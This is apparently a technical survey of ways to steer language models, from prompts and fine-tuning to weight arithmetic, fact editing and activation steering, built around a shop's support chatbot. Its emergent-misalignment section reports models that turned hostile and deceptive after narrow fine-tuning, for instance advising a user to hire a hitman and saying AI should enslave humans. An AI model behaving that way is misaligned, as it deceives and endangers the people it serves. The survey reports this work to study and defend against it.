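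The main test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality barely improved with size, and even Llama 3.3 70B, the best of its family, had a median of 0.718. At that value, a rewrite changes the text about as much in other directions as in the requested one. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed similar trends. Chang and colleagues also tried more detailed prompts on the small Llama model. The best prompt lowered miscalibration to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high.

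Orthogonality can be high even when the model changes only the properties it was asked to change. Each request in the main test covered three of the four properties, and a rewrite that changes one of them enough and the other two too little also ends up off the arrow. Requests that covered reading difficulty but not formality give clearer evidence of side effects. When Llama 3.3 70B made these texts harder to read, it also tended to make them more formal. It did worse on requests that went against this link, such as harder but less formal, than on requests that followed it, with median total errors of 0.535 and 0.404 respectively.

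Researchers wrote the prompts in both of these studies. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested what ordinary users achieve. They take the difference between the best conceivable output and the one a user actually gets, and split it in two:

r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

Here r is the value of an output to the user, r*(X) is the highest value among all possible outputs, r*(S) is the highest among those the model can produce, and h is the output the user gets. The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues sampled an output from a model and had people try to reproduce it with the same model, so the producibility gap was zero.

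In the text version, 62 participants tried to get five language models to turn news headlines into 118 goal headlines, with five attempts each. They could not use words that appeared only in the goal. Raters were very satisfied with just 17% of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the goal than the first only about half the time, which is no better than chance. A larger study with ten image models suggests that practice helped so little because much of what looks like skilful rewording may be luck over several attempts. In that study, a language model rewrote each user's first prompt without seeing the goal, and with the same number of tries it achieved 52% of the improvement that users made.

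The text task was harder than most real tasks because it banned certain words and raters compared each result with one particular headline. The shop, for example, would accept any polite reply that gives the right date.

### Limits, and the case for prompts as a baseline

Prompt wording can't adjust steering strength continuously. A user can't ask for 10% more politeness and expect to get it. Chang and colleagues used "slightly", "much" or no modifier, and they expected some miscalibration because a model may not share the user's idea of "slightly". Changing the number of statements or examples gives finer steps, but adding more doesn't reliably strengthen the effect.

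Because models are sensitive to wording, the shop has to test every new version of its prompt on real questions, and probably test it again whenever it changes models. The added text also takes up context space on every call. The examples in IBM's multiple-choice test are roughly 60 words long, so putting 100 of them before each question would add about 6,000 words that the shop would pay to process every time.

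Instructions can also conflict. When Chang and colleagues told a model not to change anything else, it tended to make the requested changes less accurately. Zhou and colleagues found that adding demonstrations to APE's instructions lowered accuracy on three of the 24 tasks, possibly because the search had fitted the instructions to prompts without demonstrations. A customer may also write, "Skip the pleasantries, when does it arrive?", and the model then has to choose between the shop's instruction and the customer's.

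The studies partly support the common argument that capable models follow instructions well enough for prompts to remain a strong baseline. The more advanced models in the persona study needed fewer statements, and larger models in the rewriting study came closer to the requested amount of change. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a generated prompt had about three times the effect of a simple steering vector. The models in the three steerability studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. For a broad aim such as politeness, a sentence in the system prompt takes minutes to try, and any more elaborate control should have to beat it. The argument is weaker when the shop needs everything else about the reply to stay the same, because side effects were only slightly smaller in larger models.

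## Structural controls: changing the weights

The shop might use a structural control if a sentence in the system prompt makes the replies polite only some of the time, or makes them polite but twice as long. The new parameters θ' can come from training, arithmetic on the weights of existing models, or a calculation that changes a single fact stored in the model.

### Fine-tuning on examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs a set D of prompts x, each with a reply y that the model should have given. For the shop, these are customer questions with courteous answers. The training program runs the model on each question and its sample reply and reads off the probability that the model gives to every token of the reply. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

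L(θ) = −Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the support model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, this token adds about 3.0 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it would add only 0.7. The program computes the gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, the program works through the data in small batches, and after many steps θ has become θ'. The loss trains the model to imitate everything in the sample replies, so if they all end with "Best wishes, Anna", the model will learn to add that signature as well as to be polite.

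### Training on preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write a good one. The older way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a reward model r on the comparisons and then trains the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

The second term penalizes moving away from a reference model p_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty.

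Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They start from the distribution that maximises the objective (reward-guided decoding can aim at the same one):

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is very expensive to estimate because it runs over all possible replies. Solving the equation for the reward gives

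r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only the language model and its reference:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log [p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p_θ(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)])]

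Here x is the prompt, y_w is the reply people preferred (the winner), and y_l is the one they rejected (the loser). p_θ is the model being trained, p_ref is the frozen reference, and E is the average over all comparisons in the data. In this formula σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), not the prompt adapter. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the penalty for moving away from the reference is now implicit in the two ratios, and β still controls it.

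Suppose β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69. If training makes the polite reply four times as probable as before and the curt one half as probable, the loss falls to 0.59. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can also fall when both replies become less probable, provided the curt one's probability drops by a larger factor.

The DPO gradient raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than RLHF and was at least as good at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

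For the politeness example, the shop would need customer questions, two replies to each, and a judgement of which is better. It could take questions from its archive, sample both replies from the support model, and have its service staff choose. If the model is so curt that the staff rarely see a polite option, the shop could generate one of the two replies with "Answer politely" in the system prompt and leave this instruction out of the training data. The method assumes that the pairs come from p_ref, which would then no longer be true. Rafailov and colleagues deal with a similar mismatch by first fine-tuning a model on the preferred replies and using it as the reference.

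The staff would also need a rule that a polite reply with the wrong delivery date always loses. If the politer reply is nearly always the longer one, training can't separate politeness from length. Some pairs should therefore contrast a short polite reply with a long curt one.

### Training a small addition

Either loss can train a LoRA module in place of the full weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than its large matrices could express. They freeze a weight matrix W and add a product of two thin matrices:

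W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k and limits how many independent directions the addition can act in. For an input vector x, the network computes Wx + BAx, with the second term scaled by a constant. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from the base model. Training updates only A and B. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288.

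After training, the shop can compute W + BA once and store it as an ordinary matrix, which leaves the model as fast as before. Subtracting BA recovers W. The shop can also keep BA as a separate module and load different modules for complaints and product advice. Prefix tuning, one of the soft-prompt methods that IBM classes as structural controls, trains added vectors instead of matrices.

### Arithmetic with whole models

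A fine-tuned model and its base have the same weights in the same places, so one can subtract one model from the other. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference a task vector and add a multiple of it to the base model:

τ = θ_ft − θ

θ' = θ + λτ

With λ = 1 the result is the fine-tuned model, and with λ = 0.5 its weights are halfway between those of the original and fine-tuned models. A negative λ moves the model away from what the fine-tuning taught. The shop could therefore adjust the steering strength continuously, which it can't do by rewording a prompt, and could choose λ by testing a few values on questions not used in training.

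Ilharco and colleagues used a negative λ to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned the model on highly toxic internet comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model, and used a classifier to rate the toxicity of 1,000 outputs. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the text and should stay low.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
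|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less probable | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Subtraction worked better than training on good examples, and training directly against the bad ones made the model unusable. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depends on the direction of the change. Perplexity on Wikipedia is a coarse check on side effects and probably wouldn't show whether the model had become evasive about sensitive topics.

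Task vectors also offer a way to merge several fine-tuned models. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general formula:

θ' = θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

If every λ is 1/n, this is the average of the n fine-tuned models. In tests with image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that merging two models kept, on average, 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy, and the best merger of eight kept 91.2%. The task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, which may explain why they interfered so little. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) still treats matching the separate models as an ideal that current ways of combining task vectors have not reached.

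A task vector for politeness contains more than politeness. Fine-tuning on courteous support replies also teaches the model about parcels, the usual length of a reply and the format of the data. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, remove much of this shared content by fine-tuning the base model twice, once on data that show the wanted behaviour and once on data that show its opposite. They then subtract one change from the other:

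w = (θ⁺ − θ) − (θ⁻ − θ) = θ⁺ − θ⁻

θ' = θ + λw

What the two fine-tunes learned in common roughly cancels out, much as CAA cancels what its two kinds of completions share. To use this method, the shop would need a second set of replies that answer the same questions curtly.

Fierro and Roger used weight steering to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and also to make models misaligned on purpose. On prompts unlike the training data, weight steering could often shift behaviour further than activation steering before the model's general abilities suffered. When fine-tuning on another task had made models sycophantic or too willing to fulfil harmful requests, weight steering partly reversed these changes while preserving the gains on the task. The results make it a serious rival to activation steering, but they cover only a few behaviours, and the method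 needs two training runs where CAA needs only forward passes.

### Editing a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed ROME (rank-one model editing) to change a single factual association in a model's weights, for example to correct the city where it places a company's head office. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with noise added to the subject's embeddings, and then restored one internal activation at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward networks of the middle layers contributed most of this effect.

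ROME treats the second matrix of one such network, W, as a memory that returns a stored value when multiplied by a key. The edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key k* for the subject by averaging the network's inner activations at the subject's last token over several short texts.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer ("Paris") when it replaces the network's output, while other predictions about the subject change as little as possible.
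3. Compute the new matrix:

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C describes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse keeps changes to other memories small. Multiplying W' by k* gives exactly v*. The added matrix has rank one, like the smallest LoRA module, but it comes from a formula instead of from training the weights.

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer stayed ahead in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this figure to 40.4%. They presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and noted that its edits work in only one direction.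 Teaching a model that the Space Needle is a city's landmark doesn't teach it to name the Space Needle when someone asks for the city's landmark.

Later tests found larger problems. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) retested single edits with an evaluation closer to real use, and ROME's success rate fell from 0.964 to 0.741 on one set of questions and from 0.955 to 0.585 on another. *SUIT* (2025) tested whether facts that follow logically from an edit also change. Across 100 edits, the three methods it compared got only 19% to 26% of these facts right.

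Repeated edits cause further damage. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a small Llama model lost much of its general knowledge as edits by ROME accumulated, and the same happened with MEMIT, a successor that can change many facts at once. AlphaEdit was more stable. It allows only changes that give zero when multiplied by the keys of the facts to be kept. But as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains, AlphaEdit estimates the permitted changes from a limited sample of keys, so each edit still slightly affects the facts to be kept, and these effects add up. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for the damage. Some directions in a model's activations carry very weak signals, and even a small edit is large by comparison. Over many edits, these directions also begin to drift.

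Training may handle a series of updates better than direct edits do. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on new facts using stories and questions that require reasoning. Over five successive batches, the models forgot only a little of what they had learned from earlier batches, and their scores on a broad knowledge test did not fall. For the shop, it is still easier to put a fact that changes every week, such as the current delivery time, in the prompt.

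### Why the changes reach far and last

Training can add new abilities to the model, while the other classes of control can only use those already in θ. Training can also reproduce the effect of a prompt without the prompt. Context distillation does this by sampling replies to the altered prompt σ(x) and fine-tuning the model to give the same replies to the plain prompt x, so that p_θ'(y | x) comes close to p_θ(y | σ(x)). The shop's plan to generate polite replies with an instruction and then train without it uses the same idea. Replacing training with a prompt is harder, because a prompt can supply a missing fact but has little room for a skill that takes many thousands of examples to teach.

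Because the new weights are part of the checkpoint, the change applies to every user and prompt, including prompts that nobody considered during training. If the shop no longer has the old checkpoint, it can recover the original weights only by subtracting the exact difference, such as BA or λτ. Fine-tuning the polite model on curt replies might make it curt again, but its weights would still differ from the originals.

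### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

One danger of changing the weights is that training on a narrow set of examples can change behaviour far outside their subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also became hostile and deceptive in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the design and later replications in a longer account in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

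The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered without comment with code that contained a security flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen. The researchers then asked it eight open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. For instance, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and it said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

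Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for teaching, say. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests complied with such requests but did not give malicious answers more generally. The percentages shouldn't be read as rates in everyday use, because the researchers selected the eight questions and, as they acknowledge, the test may not predict practical harm.

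The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to be evil, after removing those instructions from the data. GPT-4o again gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Other groups, whose work they summarise, produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, at rates of up to 40%. They found it in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and a single rank-one LoRA module was enough to cause it. A Qwen model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions also became misaligned, so such training can't be the sole cause, although it was hard to separate insecure code from misaligned answers in that test.

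One proposed explanation is that many kinds of harmful behaviour share internal features. One group found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in partly similar directions. Some questions were affected more than others, and activations recorded before the narrow training helped predict which answers would turn out badly.

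Stopping training early is not a reliable remedy. In a Qwen model, misalignment and skill at the coding task rose at different times, but Betley and colleagues found no simple stopping point that would keep the skill and avoid the harm. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar training loss. Changing the data works better. In one follow-up study, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced it. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several precautions that a company could take while fine-tuning a model for a customer. The best overall was mixing in safety examples, chosen because an aligned model predicts them much better than a misaligned one does. Fierro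 and Roger suggest monitoring the weights, and have preliminary evidence that harmful fine-tuning moves them in a similar direction to fine-tuning a model to be deliberately "evil".

If the service staff habitually reassured customers with invented delivery dates, the training data would contain thousands of small deceptions, even though courteous replies about parcels look harmless next to insecure code. Nobody has tested whether that would make a support model dishonest about other things. The shop could check by asking the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to orders and comparing its answers with the base model's.

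## State controls: changing activations

If the shop fears that fine-tuning will change more than the tone, it can leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model writes. Most such methods use a hook to add a steering vector to the residual stream. They differ in how they obtain the vector and in where, how and when they apply it, so Miehling and colleagues divide activation steering into four parts in their toolkit. An estimator learns something from data, usually a direction. A selector picks the place to intervene, such as a layer. A transform changes the activation there, and a gate determines at each step whether the transform runs.

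### Calculating a steering vector

Suppose that the activations at some layer consist of only two numbers (in real models they have thousands). The shop runs the model on two customer questions, each once with a polite answer and once with a curt one. The polite answers give the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the curt ones give (1, 1) and (1, −1). The averages are (2, 2) and (1, 0), so the steering vector is

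v = (2, 2) − (1, 0) = (1, 2)

When a new question comes in, the hook adds a multiple of v to the activation h:

h' = h + λv

The number λ is the steering strength. With λ = 0.5, the activation (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), and the layers above use this new value. A negative λ pushes towards curtness.

Subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same vector. The two differences are (2, 0) and (0, 4), and their mean is (1, 2). The differences are at right angles, so a shop that used only one of the two questions would have found a different direction.

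Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean is the best compromise by one standard. They ask which single vector, added to every negative activation, brings it closest to its positive partner, measured by the average squared distance. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and d̄ is the mean of all N differences, then

(1/N) Σ ‖dᵢ − v‖² = (1/N) Σ ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

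The first term on the right doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero when v = d̄. In the example, the average error is 5 for (1, 2) and 10 for (2, 0). No single vector can bring the average error below 5, and as Im and Li point out, the best vector on average may be poor for a particular sample. The proof also concerns distances between activations, which are only a proxy for what the model writes.

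Other estimators use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, but this may not be the direction that separates polite from curt. For example, the differences (2, 0) and (0, 4) vary along the direction (1, −2), which is far from the direction of their mean, (1, 2). A third method trains a linear classifier on the two kinds of activations and uses its weights as the vector. Im and Li compared these estimators for seven behaviours at the same layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The mean difference moved the model's multiple-choice answers furthest towards the wanted behaviour in all seven.

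### Four methods in the same terms

The table describes four well-known methods by their parts. The toolkit builds the first three from these parts. CAST also fits the scheme, and it is the only one of the four whose gate can close.

| Method | Estimator | Selector | Transform | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | Difference between one pair of prompts | One layer, a few positions in the user's prompt | Add the scaled difference | Always open |
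| CAA | Mean difference over many pairs | One layer, all positions after the prompt | Add the scaled vector | Always open |
| ITI | One classifier per attention head | The heads with the most accurate classifiers | Shift each head's output | Always open |
| CAST | PCA for the vector and for a second, condition vector | Several layers, plus one layer for the condition | Add the scaled vector | Opens if the prompt meets the condition |

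*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition (ActAdd), which needs only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The software pads them to the same number of tokens, runs the model on both, and subtracts the activations at one layer, which gives one vector for each position. It then scales these vectors and adds them to the activations at the matching positions of the user's prompt, only once, when the model first processes the prompt. The change still affects later tokens through the stored keys and values.

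Turner and colleagues made one vector by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". It worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, earlier than the middle layers they generally recommend. There, it raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. They suspect that activation steering can also produce text that no prompt can. A model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may assign eloquent mathematics such a low probability that no prompt will produce it, but changing the activations might activate both abilities at once. This is a thought experiment, and the wedding result doesn't test it, since a prompt can easily ask for weddings.

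A vector from a single pair also contains whatever else distinguishes the two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question with two answers. One half ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other with the letter of its opposite. The method, abbreviated CAA, records the activations at that letter. Because the two halves differ by a single token, most of what they share cancels out when their activations are subtracted.

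To choose the layer, Panickssery and colleagues measured the effect of steering at every layer on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. When they plotted the 7B model's activations for refusal in two dimensions, the two kinds of answers formed visible clusters at layer 10 but not at layer 9. This suggests that the model has to process the question for several layers before a usable direction exists. They kept the multipliers small because large ones made the text worse.

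Miehling and colleagues demonstrate CAA against sycophancy in Llama-2-7b-chat, using a vector learned from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers and applied at layer 15 with a multiplier of −10. The user introduces herself as a renowned language researcher, gives her opinion, and asks if the model agrees with a related claim. The unsteered model refers to her profile and chooses "Agree". The steered model replies that it has no personal opinions and that there is no consensus. This illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works, because it is a single chosen prompt and the steered reply picks neither of the two options, which could be independence or evasion. The example also steers all token positions, whereas the original method doesn't steer those in the prompt. The multiplier of −10 is hard to compare with the 2 and −2 in one of Panickssery and colleagues' examples, because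 its effect depends on the length of the vector, which the toolkit can rescale to 1.

Inference-time intervention (ITI) acts on individual attention heads. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted models to avoid common misconceptions. They paired questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark with true and false answers to make 5,918 examples. For each head, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the head's output at the last token whether the answer was true. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, for a head in the 14th layer, was right on 83.3% of examples it had not seen.

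ITI changes the outputs of only the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each of them it computes

z' = z + ασu

Here z is the head's output, u is the direction for truth, σ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along u, and α is the steering strength. If σ is 0.2, an α of 5 shifts the output by 1. Because the shift is scaled by σ, one value of α can suit heads whose outputs vary by very different amounts. The direction u can come from the probe's weights or from the difference between the average outputs for true and false answers.

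ITI raised the share of truthful answers by Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can also raise its truthfulness score by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so Li and colleagues multiplied that score by a score for how informative the answers were. The shop would face the same problem if it steered for accuracy, because a support model could avoid giving wrong delivery dates by never mentioning any. Li and colleagues advise users to set α by trial and error.

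### Steering only some prompts

The three methods with open gates steer every reply. If the shop adds a vector for apologies, the model may apologise to a customer who only wants to know if a mug is dishwasher-safe. Conditional activation steering (CAST) deals with this problem. Lee, Padhi and colleagues developed it because a vector for refusing harmful requests also made models refuse harmless ones (*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, 2024).

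CAST uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector. For refusal, Lee and colleagues paired 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or an acceptance, and took the activations at these openings. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt. To find it, they took 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt. Both estimators then centre the activations and use PCA. While the model runs, the hook computes

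h' = h + f(s) · αv

s = cos(h, proj_c h)

The projection proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The function f is the gate. It equals 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. If c is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and s is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the apology through. (Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function to the projection to make the values more predictable.)

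A grid search picks the layer to check, the threshold, and whether the gate opens above or below it, because the same condition can point in different directions at different layers. Users can also combine conditions. For example, the shop could open the gate if a prompt resembles a complaint about either a late or a damaged parcel. Once the condition is met, the vector stays on for the rest of the reply. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the published code checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, so this gate can't react to what the model writes in its reply.

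In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a small Qwen model was asked to name two countries that use the euro. With the refusal vector alone, it declined to answer. With the gate, it answered, but wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. The gate can only remove unwanted refusals and doesn't improve the model's knowledge of geography.

### Learned and adaptive methods

Even with a good gate, the methods above apply the same shift to every activation they steer. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. An activation that already represents politeness moves as far as one that represents curtness, which may be why steering can make a courteous reply gushing.

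Low-rank representation fine-tuning (ReFT) can avoid this. It freezes the model's weights and trains a small function that edits the activation:

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are r directions at right angles to one another, with r much smaller than the dimension of h. Rh gives the activation's current position along these directions, and Wh + b gives the target position. The formula replaces Rh with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. R, W and b are trained, for example on courteous answers with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning.

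In the two-number example, suppose R contains only the direction of (1, 2), W is zero, and b is the average position of the polite activations along that direction. The curt activation (0, 1) then becomes (0.8, 2.6), while (2, 2) doesn't move because it is already at the target. With a nonzero W, the target can depend on the input.

Other methods keep a direction or a set of components fixed and vary the strength. Semantics-adaptive dynamic intervention (SADI), as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes it, finds the activation components that differ most between contrasting examples. During generation, it amplifies these components in proportion to their size for the current input, so two customers' questions are steered by different amounts. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds variable scaling to existing steering methods, whereas CAST steers at full strength or not at all.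 Heyman and Vandeputte's state control, which imitates a prompt, also varies in strength from token to token.

Instead of adding a vector, *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a plane that contains the target direction. The user sets an angle, usually between 0° and 180°, and an adaptive variant rotates only activations that already point partly towards the target. Rotation keeps the activation's length the same. In the example, adding 0.5v to (0, 1) roughly doubled its length, from 1 to 2.06, but rotating (0, 1) all the way to the direction of v gives about (0.45, 0.89), which still has length 1. The angle also has a natural maximum, whereas λ has none, so a user can raise λ until the activations are unlike any that the model produced in training.

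#### Feedback from layer to layer

Methods that steer at several layers have another difficulty, because a push at one layer changes what the next layer receives. Later layers may weaken the push or exaggerate it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a remedy from engineering. A PID controller corrects a machine according to its current error (the proportional term), the sum of its past errors (the integral term) and the latest change in the error (the derivative term). Nguyen and colleagues put layers in place of time. The error r(k) is the gap at layer k between the mean activations of wanted and unwanted examples, and the vector to add is

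u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

Each of the three K values sets the weight of one term. Suppose the gap, reduced to a single number, is 4, 2 and 1 at three successive layers, and the weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. At the third layer, the controller adds 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55, whereas a method with only the first term would add 1.

Nguyen and colleagues show that ActAdd and several related methods in effect use only the proportional term. They prove that these methods don't fully close the gap if the layers keep disturbing the activations. Under certain conditions, the integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can affect. It also tends to overshoot at first, which the derivative term reduces.

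The feedback in PID steering comes from gaps averaged over the training examples, not from correcting each reply. In the sequential version, the software calculates the vector for one layer, applies it to those examples, and measures the gap left at the next layer. Once it has finished, every user gets the same vectors. The measured gain over steering with the first term alone was modest. On a small Gemma model, 0.51% of outputs were toxic with all three terms and 0.68% with only the first, each with a margin of ±0.21.

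#### Training the vector itself

A mean difference describes how activations differ between two sets of existing texts, but it is calculated without checking how adding the vector affects what the model writes. Trained vectors are meant to address this. Reference-free preference steering (RePS) uses pairs of replies, as DPO does, but it trains an intervention on the activations and leaves the weights frozen. Training aims to make the reply that shows the target concept more probable than the other reply when the vector is added, and less probable when the concept is suppressed. Unlike DPO, RePS doesn't compare these probabilities with those of a reference model.

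*SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a steering vector that can change only a few interpretable features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and can convert the list back. From 16,000 or 32,000 features, the method first keeps the 128 that best separate positive from negative examples. It then trains 50 classifiers on these features and uses the average of their weights to narrow the set further. The steering vector's training loss rewards moving negative examples towards the positive average and away from the negative one, and penalises steering that makes the text less fluent.

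### When steering goes the wrong way

Steering vectors often work on average while failing on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's opinions and character traits, with a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 chat model. For each question they measured

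m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer)

Tan and colleagues repeated the measurement at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A steep upward slope means the vector works well. A downward slope means adding the vector makes the wanted answer less likely, which they call anti-steerability. In several datasets, almost half the questions had a downward slope.

The measure is sensitive enough to register shifts too small to change the model's answer. Suppose that steering raises the logit of the polite answer from 1.0 to 1.5 and that of the curt one from 2.0 to 2.2. Then m rises from −1.0 to −0.7, which counts as a success, but the curt answer still has the higher logit. Likewise, many of the reversed cases may be small shifts that leave the chosen answer the same. Even so, it is a bad sign for a control if the direction of its effect is close to random.

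This is partly because a vector can capture something other than the intended behaviour. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that the wanted answer was equally often A or B, and equally often "Yes" or "No" where these were the options. Yet steering moved the models towards the wanted answer more easily when it was labelled with one letter than with the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. In some datasets, such biases accounted for much of the variation between questions, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

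Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied vectors calculated without those instructions. Vectors that had worked before usually still worked, but less well on average, especially in the Qwen model. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do. The shop should therefore test its vector again whenever it edits the system prompt.

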